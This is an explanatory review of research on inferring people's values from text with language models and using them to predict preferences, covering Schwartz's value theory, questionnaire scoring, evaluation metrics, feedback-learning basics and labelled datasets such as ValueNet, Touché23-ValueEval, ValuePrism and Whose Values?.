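# Learning Human Values from Text and Using Them to Predict Preferences

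## What is being measured, and the steps from text to alignment

Values are lasting aims, such as security or independence, that guide a person's choices across many situations. Psychologists have measured them with questionnaires for decades. Because people's writing also reflects what they care about, researchers have built programs that try to identify values from text. More recently, they have asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to infer a person's values from their writing and then predict what that person would say they prefer. Interest in this work comes partly from psychology and partly from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to what people want and value.

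Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tried this with 20 people, who texted a chatbot for about a month. The chatbot's instructions were to behave like a curious friend and did not mention values. One participant, a business analyst (P10), sent 214 messages over 47 days, and in one she wrote: "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist." A language model then read her messages and filled in a 57-item values questionnaire on her behalf. She had also filled it in herself. One item describes someone to whom it is important that no one should ever shame them. The model answered 6 out of 6, "very much like me", with 95% confidence. She had answered 3, and explained that she doesn't really care what other people think of her. Another item describes someone who always looks for different things to do. Both she and the model answered 6, and the model cited her remarks about wanting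 unusual adventures.

The messages contained evidence of shame but much less evidence that avoiding shame was one of her aims, and the model wrongly treated the feeling as a value. Her own answer could also be wrong, since a few participants decided after reading the model's reasons that they had misread a question.

### Text, author and society

A sentence can convey a value that its author does not hold. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) studies value expression, the extent to which a social media post conveys a given value. One example is a post pointing out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who labelled it agreed that it strongly expressed concern for equality and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about what we can tell from looking at other people, while others saw little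 humility in it.

So even the value in the text depends partly on the reader, and when all readers agree on a label, the author may still not hold that value. A charity's press officer might have written the post, or someone might have been quoting it to mock it. People also hold values that they never express in writing.

Inferring a society's values from text is a further step from inferring a person's. The sociologist Hermann Dülmer distinguishes individual values, which describe people, from cultural values, which describe and compare whole societies, and notes that researchers still dispute whether the distinction is sound. A simpler, practical problem for work on text is that a million posts from one country mostly record what its heaviest posters chose to write about, so their average may not match the values of the population or of any person in it.

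### Values and preferences

A preference is a ranking of one particular option above another. Yun and colleagues distinguish values from preferences and from beliefs, which concern what a person takes to be true. Neither a value nor a preference can be inferred from the other alone. For example, someone may prefer a permanent job at an old firm to a contract at a new one because she values security, or because she values living near her parents. A colleague who values security just as much may choose the new firm because he believes the old one is about to fail.

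There are two kinds of evidence about preferences. A stated preference is what a person reports when asked. Economists have long worked instead with revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do. The two can differ in the same person. P9, a historian in the study by Yun and colleagues, rated herself 5 out of 6 on caring for nature, while the model gave her 2. She said the gap was fair because she cared about nature but was not doing much about it. It is not obvious which number an AI system acting for her should use.

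The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026) writes that most AI systems in wide use are based on the assumption that behaving in line with people's preferences also means behaving in line with their values. It adds that philosophers and empirical researchers distinguish several types of preference, which reflect what people need and desire to different degrees.

### Schwartz's theory and its questionnaire

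Most of the research on values in text takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), he derives the values from three requirements that every human group faces: meeting people's bodily needs, coordinating their actions with one another, and keeping the group alive. He arranges the values in a circle so that neighbouring values are compatible, meaning one action can serve both, and values on opposite sides conflict. Defying an authority, for instance, serves independence and excitement but goes against conformity.

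The circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, so researchers can divide it into as many values as they find useful. Schwartz first divided it into 10. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it into 19 and tested this version on 6,059 people in 10 countries. The table lists the values in order around the circle, so the values in the first and last rows are also neighbours.

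| Group | 10 basic values | 19 narrower values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Freedom of thought; freedom of action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards |
| | Power | Control over people; control over resources |
| Between self-enhancement and conservation | (once part of power) | Face: protecting one's public image |
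| Conservation | Security | Personal safety; stability of society |
| | Tradition | Keeping customs and religion |
| | Conformity | Following rules; not upsetting others |
| Between conservation and self-transcendence | (once part of tradition) | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Being dependable; caring for one's own circle |
| | Universalism | Justice for all people; protecting nature; tolerance |

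Dividing values into narrower categories sometimes matters a good deal. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued the stability of society tended to expect harm from immigration, while valuing one's own safety did not predict what people expected. A program that combines the two as "security" would miss this difference. The item that led the model to err in P10's case belongs to face, which concerns humiliation in front of others, not private embarrassment.

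If religious people score highest on tradition, the circle also implies that religiosity's link with the other values should weaken step by step in both directions around it, down to hedonism. Researchers can check this prediction, and scores that a program reads from text should show the same pattern.

Schwartz wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to measure these values. Each item describes a person in a sentence, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). They rate descriptions rather than abstractions such as "equality" because the idea is that people can recognise their values in somebody else even if they have never put them into words. The current version has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values.

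A person's score for a value is their average rating of its three items minus their average rating of all 57 items. Subtracting the overall average is called centring. Suppose Ana rates the tradition items 4, 5 and 3, and Ben rates them 4, 4 and 4. Both average 4.0 for tradition, but Ana averages 4.8 over the whole questionnaire and Ben averages 3.1. Ana's centred score for tradition is therefore 4.0 − 4.8 = −0.8, and Ben's is 4.0 − 3.1 = +0.9. This means that tradition matters less to Ana than her other values do on average, and more to Ben than his do.

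Schwartz recommends centring because he holds that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and so on how important each value is relative to the rest. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that the average that centring removes may carry information, because a person who rates every value low may be less guided by values. They also cite an analysis of 60 studies in which centring changed the correlation between valuing power and having an agreeable personality from −.25 to −.57. Centring seems right for predicting which of two options someone will pick, but it discards their tendency to give high or low ratings, which helps predict the rating they will give on the next survey question.

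The questionnaire uses three items to measure each value, with some error. Schwartz reports an average reliability of .72 for the 19 values, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Under standard test theory, even perfect predictions of people's true scores on a value would therefore correlate with their questionnaire scores at only about .85, the square root of .72.

### Telling a good prediction from an easy one

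Researchers often use rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho, to compare a model's account of a person's values with the person's own. They rank the values by importance in each account and take the difference, d, between each value's two ranks. For n values without ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Suppose a woman ranks security, benevolence, self-direction, achievement and power in that order, and a model swaps the first two and the last two. Four values are each off by one place, so Σd² is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

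Rho doesn't measure how far the model's ratings are from the person's, so a model that rates every value one point too high still scores a perfect 1. The person may well object to those ratings. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues called the model's answers a good try, "but 6 is not the number I'd give."

A more serious problem is that people's priorities are similar. In most societies, the average person ranks benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. A program that gave everyone this average ranking would therefore get a respectable rho without any information about the individual. Yun and colleagues found a correlation of about .58 between the model's value scores and the participants' own. How much of that reflects information about the individual depends on what the average ranking would have scored.

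A baseline provides that comparison. It is a simple predictor, such as everyone's most common answer, that a method must beat to show it has learned something. In the same study, participants rated how much unlabelled answers, written by a model in their name, sounded like them, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Answers drawn from their own chats scored 77%. The baseline, answers written from randomly chosen values, scored 51%, apparently because bland and agreeable text sounds a little like everybody. The chats therefore added 26 points. The gap was 42 points against answers written to be the participant's opposite, which scored 35%, but this larger gap is less meaningful.

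Researchers also have to test the program on data it did not see while learning, since it can memorise its examples. Holding back some of each person's posts tests whether the program can handle new text from a familiar author. To test whether it would work on a stranger, researchers have to hold back every post by some of the people.

### How preferences train AI models

Developers also use people's preferences to train AI systems themselves. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text and have it write several answers to the same request. Paid raters choose the answer they like better, and these choices are the preference data. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer that raters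 chose. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In the common version, the gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a rater picks one over the other. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. A newer method, direct preference optimization, learns from the same pairs without a separate reward model.

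Such a record doesn't show why the rater chose one answer over the other. The chosen answer may have been kinder, more accurate, or just longer. When developers pool many raters' choices into one score, they also lose the differences between raters. According to Kirk and colleagues, most collections give raters no way to reject both answers.

### The chain and where it can break

Using people's writing to align an AI depends on three claims: that a program can infer a person's values from text, that those values predict the person's preferences, and that an AI guided by the predicted preferences will act well.

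Each step can fail even if the others succeed. The model can misread values from text. One participant never talked about national security, so the model rated it unimportant to him, giving it a 2, but he had rated it 5. A correct profile can still yield wrong predictions, because choices also depend on beliefs and circumstances. Even perfect predictions of someone's preferences don't ensure alignment, because a system could use them to sell that person things.

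A model may predict a person's answers correctly from their age, or from what most people say, without measuring the person's values, so accurate predictions do not show that its profile of those values is correct. Errors in measuring values also weaken predictions based on them. If a program's estimate of a value correlates at .6 with the value, and the value correlates at .4 with some answer, then the estimate should correlate with the answer at about .6 × .4 = .24, provided that the text carries no other clue to the answer.

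Much alignment research uses preferences without first defining values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four influential papers on training with human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treat value alignment as a central concern. Of these, 79% neither define nor describe values and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, yet 90% treat values as measurable. 91% don't mention any specific group whose values the AI should follow. One exception they quote is the 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which acknowledges that its model was aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the team's own labellers and researchers, and not to "any broader notion of 'human values'".

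Using preferences as a stand-in for values assumes that preferences track values closely enough for the purpose. That assumption can be reasonable, but readers can't check it if a paper never defines values.

Smart and colleagues openly criticize the field, and they scored the papers themselves, with two of them reading each one. Some of their figures are more reliable than others. The two readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values at all, the basis of the 79% figure, which is only modestly better than chance when most answers are the same. They agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so their finding that 53% treat them as fixed deserves little weight.

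## Choosing the values and collecting labelled text

Many papers on aligning AI never define values, but researchers who train a program to detect values must define them, because the program learns from text that people have labelled. Before the labelling starts, the researchers choose a list of values, a kind of text, the raters, and what to ask them. These choices largely determine what the finished program measures.

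### Which values to look for

Most projects start from Schwartz's list, which lets researchers compare labels on text with survey results and check them against the circle. But people also argue from values that the list leaves out. In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) compared Schwartz's list with three others on a sample of arguments and added nine values, for a total of 54 in 20 categories. Being logical and having an objective view, for example, now form their own category. Raters made 48 suggestions for missing values, such as "be fair" and "be modern", but the researchers judged that their list already covered most of them.

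Moral foundations theory offers a much shorter list: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It suits research on moral judgement, but it leaves out ambition and pleasure, which matter when someone chooses a job or a holiday. A short list isn't necessarily easier to apply. Kiesel and colleagues cite an attempt to sort arguments by foundation in which people agreed little because the foundations are vague.

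Researchers can also collect values in free text, without a fixed list. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 name the values, rights and duties that bear on everyday situations. Their dataset, ValuePrism, contains about 4,200 differently worded values. Free wording lets labels fit the situation. For example, when someone considers lying to protect a friend's feelings, the friend's well-being is a reason to lie and honesty is a reason not to. But the wordings overlap. A model trained on ValuePrism lists both "rule-following" and "law-abiding behavior" as reasons against driving at a road's maximum speed. Anyone comparing two people's values would have to decide whether to count these as one value or two.

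*Labels have Human Values* (2026) returns to a fixed list, Schwartz's 10 values. A language model scored each value's importance to each ValuePrism entry from 1 to 5, and the entry received every value that scored 4 or more. Ten psychologists then marked 3,000 of these assignments as correct or incorrect.

### Which texts to label

Arguments are a natural source of text about values because people give reasons when they argue. They rarely name the values behind those reasons, so raters have to identify them. One argument for economic sanctions in the Touché23-ValueEval dataset is that they provide security and ensure that citizens are treated fairly. Raters labelled it with the security of society and concern for justice.

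Those labels don't necessarily reflect the writer's own values. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024) took 79% of the 9,324 arguments in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* from an earlier collection, in which paid workers each wrote one argument for and one against a given position. Because these workers were assigned both sides, their arguments reveal little about what they value.

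The topics also determine which values appear. Justice appears in 24% of the arguments and pleasure in about 3%. Loyalty towards friends appears in 0.4%, or fewer than 40 arguments, which is too few for a program to learn much about it.

Short scenarios cover more of private life. For *ValueNet*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) took 21,374 one-sentence scenarios from a database of social situations. They searched for words from Schwartz's definitions of each value, words that people associate with those, and words that a language model places close to them. This search is quick but favours scenarios that use the expected vocabulary. A sentence about a man who drives his neighbour to dialysis every week may express benevolence without containing any of the search words.

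News articles and party manifestos contain carefully edited sentences about public affairs, and they often express the views of the people they report on. Social media posts are closer to what people write unprompted, but they are often hard to understand out of context. Epstein and colleagues collected 142,652 public English posts from X (formerly Twitter) and used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to filter them. It classified 37% as too hard to understand, and the researchers dropped these, so the posts that people labelled were easier to follow than those in an ordinary feed. The filter was rough, matching the majority view of three researchers 70% of the time on a balanced test set.

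None of these datasets pairs a text with its author's answers to a values questionnaire, so a program trained on them learns only how readers respond to a text.

### What to ask, and whom

Raters answered 54 separate yes-or-no questions about each Touché argument. Under the instructions in an earlier version of the paper, by Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023), raters should answer yes if someone could give the justification in the question for the argument, even if they disagree with it themselves. This test is lenient, and 94% of the arguments ended up with at least two values. Direct questions help by making raters consider every value, including those they wouldn't have thought of.

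Qiu and colleagues asked about one value at a time. Their label is +1 if the scenario promotes the value, −1 if it hinders it, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The sign matters for predicting preferences because a person who values tradition will probably like a plan that promotes it and dislike one that hinders it. A label that recorded only "tradition" would be the same for both plans.

Raters also need to know whose values to judge. In *Towards Estimating Personal Values in Song Lyrics*, Demetriou, Kim and colleagues (2024) told raters to judge the values of the song's speaker, not the songwriter's, since the speaker may be a character.

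Researchers can measure agreement by counting how often two raters choose the same label, but some matches happen by chance. Kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For ValueNet, Qiu and colleagues report 64.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.48, which implies about 32% agreement by chance, as expected with three labels. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two raters labelled each of 1,000 Russian texts with its main value, chosen from Schwartz's 10, and agreed on 62.4% of them. That is slightly less than for ValueNet, but kappa is higher, at 0.582, because with 10 labels chance produces only about 10% agreement.

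The measured success rate also depends on whether one or both raters must agree with a label. Two AI models had already chosen a label for each of the Russian texts. At least one of the two raters chose the same label for 95% of the texts, but both did so for only 61%.

Most projects hire raters online and screen them. Of the 681 workers who took part in ValueNet, 443 passed the qualification test. For the newer half of the Touché arguments, the researchers rehired 13 people who had passed their earlier selection. These 13 gave 774,360 yes-or-no answers, nearly 60,000 each on average, so their personal reading habits strongly affect the labels. All the Touché raters had a Western background, but some of the arguments come from a Chinese website and a medieval collection of Islamic texts. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues warn that such raters may misread the values in texts from other cultures.

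Averaging more raters per text makes the label more reliable, even when individuals disagree. If a single rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Demetriou and colleagues had a median of 27 Americans rate each of 360 lyrics, and the reliability of the averages exceeded 0.9 for every value. By the formula, 27 raters can reach 0.9 with an individual reliability of only 0.25, but three such raters would reach only 0.5.

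Average ratings can be stable even when people interpret a song differently. Demetriou and colleagues turned each person's ratings into a ranking and found 62 songs for which people ranked none of the 10 values consistently.

### The older datasets and what they are used for now

The datasets from before 2025 differ so much that their agreement figures are hard to compare directly.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | How people made or checked the labels |
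|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | 21,374 one-sentence scenarios | Promotes, hinders or is unrelated to one of 10 values | Four raters each; 64.9% agreement, kappa 0.48 |
| Touché23-ValueEval | 9,324 arguments from six sources | Yes or no for each of 54 values | Three raters each; alpha 0.41 |
| ValueEval'24 | About 3,000 news articles and manifestos, split into sentences | 19 values, each attained or constrained | Raters marked the words that express the value |
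| ValuePrism | 31,000 situations | 218,000 values, rights and duties in free text | GPT-4 wrote them; all three raters approved 91% of a sample |
| *Whose Values?* | 5,211 posts from X | Strength from 0 to 6 for each of 19 values | Median of six raters each; average rank correlation 0.201 |

Alpha, in the second row, is Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the ETHICS dataset in 2020. Qiu and colleagues describe it as a test of whether a language model knows basic concepts of morality. A model could pass it without identifying which value is at stake or who holds that value. In research on values, ETHICS is mainly useful for testing models trained on other data. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) includes it among the tests of the model trained on ValuePrism.

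ValueNet's makers wanted chatbots that speak in line with a given personality. Other researchers later combined ValueNet with the arguments of Kiesel and colleagues to train a detector of values in Reddit comments. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), a study of AI-generated debates, cites both ValueNet and Touché23-ValueEval. The standard version of ValueNet keeps only items on which at least three of the four raters agreed. Another version includes disputed items but labels them "unrelated". That seems wrong, since a scenario is clearly related to a value if two raters think it promotes the value and two think it hinders it.

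Mirzakhmedova and colleagues made Touché23-ValueEval for a 2023 competition. They used a program that estimates how reliable each rater is to merge the three raters' answers. One of the researchers then reviewed 727 arguments on which raters had disagreed, so the final labels follow that person's judgement on many of the hardest cases.

Researchers now use its successor, ValueEval'24, to compare detectors. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) and *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) both use the English version, which the former notes is a machine translation. The original labels distinguish a value that a sentence presents as attained from one that it presents as constrained, but both studies merge the two. With merged labels, a report that crime has fallen and a report that it has doubled both count as "security". Such labels are adequate for finding out what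 an article is about, but they don't show whether it presents a value as attained or constrained.

ValuePrism's 91% comes from an easier task than the other figures, which are much lower. Raters saw a value that GPT-4 had proposed, with an explanation, and judged whether it was good. People will approve many sensible suggestions that they would not have made themselves. The raters suggested a missing value only 0.35% of the time, which could mean that GPT-4's lists were nearly complete or that few raters bothered to add anything.

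Sorensen and colleagues also asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with 683 of ValuePrism's entries. They found no statistically significant differences between groups, though individuals within each group may still have disagreed. Researchers now use ValuePrism mostly to study which considerations are relevant to a decision, but also to test predictions of people's judgements.

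### A dataset built to study disagreement

For *Whose Values?*, Epstein and colleagues collected several people's labels for each post and kept them separate. In May 2024, 281 American users of X installed a browser extension that copied posts from their feeds. Most posts express few values, so a random sample would have contained little about the rarer ones. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o roughly score every post for all 19 values, then drew posts for each value from those with high scores. This worked for every value except humility. Human raters later gave the posts GPT-4o had scored high on protecting nature an average of 3.08 out of 6 for that value, compared with 0.47 for the other posts. For humility, the averages were 1.43 and 1.35.

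The 1,079 raters, also Americans, spent about an hour on the task and rated 30 posts each. They first trained on four invented posts that clearly expressed particular values, and couldn't continue until they had answered correctly. They were then tested on four more posts that, according to an earlier study, clearly did or did not express freedom of action or face. Anyone who got fewer than two right had to leave. This was a low bar, because if each answer was a yes or no, someone guessing at random would have an 11 in 16 chance of passing. The test removed the most confused raters but probably left some who were unsure what the values meant.

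Rating 19 values for each of 30 posts would have required 570 judgements per person, so the researchers used branching labels. Raters first considered broad groups of values, such as conservation, and saw the narrower values within a group only if they had marked the group as present. This saves a lot of time, but one different decision about a broad group can change several scores within it. For example, a rater who sees no conservation in a Christmas post is not asked how much tradition it expresses.

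When two people scored the same post on the 19 values, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.201. The average correlation between a person and GPT-4o, without any special training, was lower, at 0.165. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so this figure is weak evidence about the best models now. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the average ratings of the 600 posts that people had agreed on most. Its correlation with individual people rose to 0.294, which is higher than the 0.260 between a person and the average of the post's other raters.

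The last step was to adapt the predictions to each rater, using their answers to 25 calibration questions. To find these questions, the researchers had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gives 570 combinations of post and value. They subtracted the average for each combination from its ratings, leaving only the disagreement, and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in it. One pattern might be that people who see tradition in a religious post also tend to see caring in it. For each of the 25 strongest patterns, the researchers picked the combination of post and value that was most typical of it. For instance, raters judge how much a post about "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects novelty in one question and pleasure in another.

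The 25 patterns explain 86% of the disagreement in that first group. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 51 people can produce at most 50 patterns, and the strongest 25 of 50 always explain at least half of the disagreement. The questions also leave out some values, including humility, which raters disagreed about more than almost any other.

For each value, the researchers then trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each forest predicts a rater's score for a post from the fine-tuned model's scores for that post and the rater's 25 answers. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.334 with people's actual ratings.

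Part of the gain from 0.294 to 0.334 may not come from information about the individual. A random forest can also correct general errors in the language model's scores, and it gives finer scores than whole numbers. Running the same forests without the 25 answers would have separated these effects from the effect of the answers, but the reported comparisons don't include this. The researchers also held back posts rather than people for testing, so the result doesn't show how well the method works for someone new.

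### How to read a correlation of 0.2

Rank correlation understates agreement when ratings are sparse, so people may agree more about the values in a post than a correlation of 0.201 suggests. In an example from Epstein and colleagues, two raters each see only one value in a post. Ana gives tradition a 1 and everything else a 0, while Ben gives caring a 1 and everything else a 0.

Eighteen of the 19 scores in each list are tied, so the simple formula for rho doesn't apply, and one has to correlate the ranks directly. With only two different scores in each list, this gives the same result as correlating the ones and zeros themselves:

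- The numerator is the number of values that both marked, minus the number expected by chance: 0 − (1 × 1)/19 = −1/19.
- The denominator is the spread of the scores, which is the same for both raters: 1 − 1/19 = 18/19.
- The correlation is −1/19 divided by 18/19, or −1/18, which is about −0.056. The paper gives it as −0.05.

Yet Ana and Ben gave the same score to 17 of the 19 values. If Ben had marked tradition as well as caring, the correlation would have risen to 0.69. If neither had marked any value, they would have agreed perfectly, but the correlation would have been undefined and the researchers would have excluded the pair. The average of 0.201 therefore understates how much people agree, particularly about which values a post does not express.

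For this reason Epstein and colleagues advise against reading the figures as absolute measures of quality, and use them to compare methods. But a model can also do well in these comparisons by hedging. A model that can't predict whether a reader will see tradition or caring in the post might rank tradition first, caring second and the other 17 values below them without ties. Its ranking would have a correlation of 0.39 with Ana's and 0.34 with Ben's, although theirs have a correlation of −0.056 with each other. So if people agree with a model more than with one another, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the model has learned how each of them reads.

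The study also reports average distances on the scale from 0 to 6. On average, an individual's score for a value was 1.11 points from the average of the other raters, while the fine-tuned model's score was 0.76 points from the group's average. Here too, a model that has learned to give average answers will be closer to the average than most individuals are.

The distances vary a good deal by value, with 1.62 points for humility but only 0.41 for personal safety. Raters agreed on personal safety because few posts express it, so most raters gave it a 0. Their agreement is not evidence that people share a clear idea of personal safety.

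### Error or a different reading

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement between raters as error and removed it by taking a majority vote. Epstein and colleagues side with perspectivism, the view that different labels can reflect real differences in how people read. Both views are probably right about some of the disagreement, so it is useful to ask how much is error and how much reflects real differences.

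Raters' comments suggest that some of their disagreement comes from noticing different things in the same post. One post described a football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater wrote about the importance of thanking those who inspire us, and saw caring and dependability. Another wrote that the post was about the player's success, and saw achievement. In response to a post about a solar storm, one rater praised its author for warning others, while another thought of the beauty of the northern lights. These readings don't contradict each other. The first rater might well have agreed that the football post also expressed achievement if asked directly, so asking raters about every value might remove some of this disagreement.

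For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value themselves also predicted how likely they were to see it in a post. The eight were control over people, control over resources, achievement, freedom of thought, freedom of action, excitement, personal safety and the stability of society. If there were no real connection, 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one such result, so eight are unlikely to be due to chance. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto what they read. But humility, caring and dependability, the values with the most disagreement, are not among the eight, so even if projection is real, it may explain little of the disagreement about them.

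In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way a person labels a text's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (the "SEAT" of the title) helps to predict how they label its values. Five computer science students labelled all five in 50 comments from a Dutch municipality's survey on energy policy. The students broadly agreed on the comments' topics (kappa 0.514) but agreed on their values barely more than chance (0.014). They had been reminded that their judgements were subjective and should reflect their own perspectives, which may have encouraged them to differ.

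The researchers then used a small language model to predict each student's value labels. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when the model finds more of the student's labels and falls when it adds wrong ones. Without any information about the student, the average score was 0.217. When they also gave the model the student's SEAT labels for the comment and for nine similar ones, the average rose to about 0.35. The score improved most for the student who knew the most about value theory, from 0.228 to 0.444. Supplying only one kind of label, such as emotion, did not improve the scores overall.

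The value labels contain some signal, because extra information couldn't have helped if they were pure noise. But it isn't clear that the signal is personal. A summary of a comment's argument and topic could help a small model understand the comment, whoever wrote the summary. Dobrinoiu and colleagues could have checked this by giving the model a different student's SEAT labels. With 50 comments and five raters, the result is only a first indication.

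A more direct test would be to have the same people label the same posts again a few weeks later. If a rater sees humility in a post the first time but not the second, the disagreement is noise, and no method can predict it from her character. Two raters who disagree with each other but both repeat their original labels read the post differently. The raters in *Whose Values?* labelled each of their posts once, so the study can't separate noise from stable differences between raters. The small improvement from the calibration questions suggests that some of the difference is stable, but part of that improvement may have other causes.

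Until someone measures this, it makes sense for researchers to publish every rater's labels along with the merged ones, because readers can't recover individual labels from a majority vote.

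## Training a program to detect values and scoring it

Most detectors learn from merged labels. Their task is to predict such labels for texts they have not seen.

### From word lists to large language models

The simplest detectors count words. Researchers list words for each value, and the program divides the number of listed words in a sentence by the sentence's length. If the list for tradition contains "customs", the sentence "The village keeps its old customs" scores 1/6, or about 0.17. The method needs little computation, and anyone can see why a sentence got its score. But "Customs officers stopped the lorry" scores 1/5 despite having nothing to do with tradition, and a sentence about a family that has baked the same Easter bread since 1920 might score 0.

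Most entries in value-detection competitions have instead fine-tuned a language model from the BERT family. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned general patterns of language by filling in missing words. Such a model turns a sentence into a list of numbers (768 in the base version of DeBERTa, a later Microsoft model) that depend on each word's context. For each value, a final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Training compares the scores with the raters' labels and adjusts the model's weights to move the scores towards 1 for values the raters marked and towards 0 for the rest. A decision threshold then turns scores into labels. With a threshold of 0.5, a sentence that scores 0.6 for tradition gets that label.

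A large language model can detect values without training on labelled sentences. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, the model receives a prompt with a one-line definition of each of the 19 values and has to list those present in a sentence, or answer "NONE". Researchers still need some labelled text to measure how well this works. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, the small model Ministral 8B scored twice as high with the best of four prompts as with the worst.

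### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. It is a poor measure for rare values, because a program can be right nearly every time by always answering no.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sentences express hedonism. A detector marks 15 sentences, of which 6 are correct.

- Precision is the share of marked sentences that are correct: 6/15 = 0.4.
- Recall is the share of the real cases that the detector found: 6/10 = 0.6.
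- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.48/1.0 = 0.48.

The detector wrongly marked 9 sentences and missed 4, so its accuracy is 98.7%. A program that never marks hedonism makes 10 mistakes and reaches 99.0% accuracy, but its recall and F1 are both 0.

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the values. Each value counts equally, however rare it is, so a detector can't get a high macro F1 by doing well only on the common ones.

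### The ValueEval competitions

Thirty-nine teams entered the 2023 competition, which used the Touché arguments with their labels grouped into 20 categories. The winning entry, *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Schroter, Dementieva and Groh, 2023), averaged the scores of 12 fine-tuned models and used a threshold of 0.26, which gave the best F1 on 300 held-out arguments. Its F1 on the main test was 0.56, compared with 0.42 for a single BERT model and 0.26 for a baseline that assigned every value to every argument.

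The winning system did much worse on arguments from other sources, scoring 0.34 on Islamic religious texts and 0.25 on *New York Times* texts about COVID-19, where plain BERT scored 0.24. After the competition, Schroter and colleagues tested a single DeBERTa model, which scored 0.55 on the main test and 0.37 on the newspaper texts. The winning system, which averaged 12 models, scored 0.01 higher than the single model on the main test but 0.12 lower on the newspaper texts.

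Scores also varied widely between values. In *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel et al., 2023), the best score for protecting nature was 0.87, but no team got above 0.39 for stimulation, hedonism, face or humility.

The overall scores from 2023 are not comparable with later ones, because the organisers averaged precision and recall across values before computing F1. Suppose one value has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1. Each has an F1 of 0.33, so the usual macro F1, which averages the F1 scores, is also 0.33. The 2023 formula gives 0.6, because average precision and average recall are both 0.6. It never gives a lower score than the usual macro F1.

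The 2024 competition moved to single sentences from news articles and party manifestos. *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché* (Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry for all nine of the competition's languages. The best English entry had a macro F1 of about 0.28. A sentence contains less evidence than an argument, and only about 3% of the possible labels in this dataset are positive, so this score doesn't mean that detectors had got worse. With so few positive labels, a program that assigned every value to every sentence would score about 0.06.

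Researchers have kept using the 2023 arguments. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues roughly matched the winning system with one fine-tuned language model, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) combined a larger Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *EAVIT*. They trained the Llama model to explain each label it gave, and added about 8,000 artificial examples, many of them for rare values. The Llama model labels each argument five times. EAVIT accepts values that appear in all five answers and rejects those that appear in none. It sends the rest, 3.3 on average, to GPT-4o with their definitions.

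This system scored 0.69, compared with 0.57 for the trained Llama model alone and 0.58 for GPT-4o alone when it reasoned about each of the 20 values separately. It also needed only about an eighth as much input text for the large model, because most definitions were no longer necessary. But the main results cover only the competition's principal test, so they don't show whether EAVIT avoids the winner's problem with new sources.

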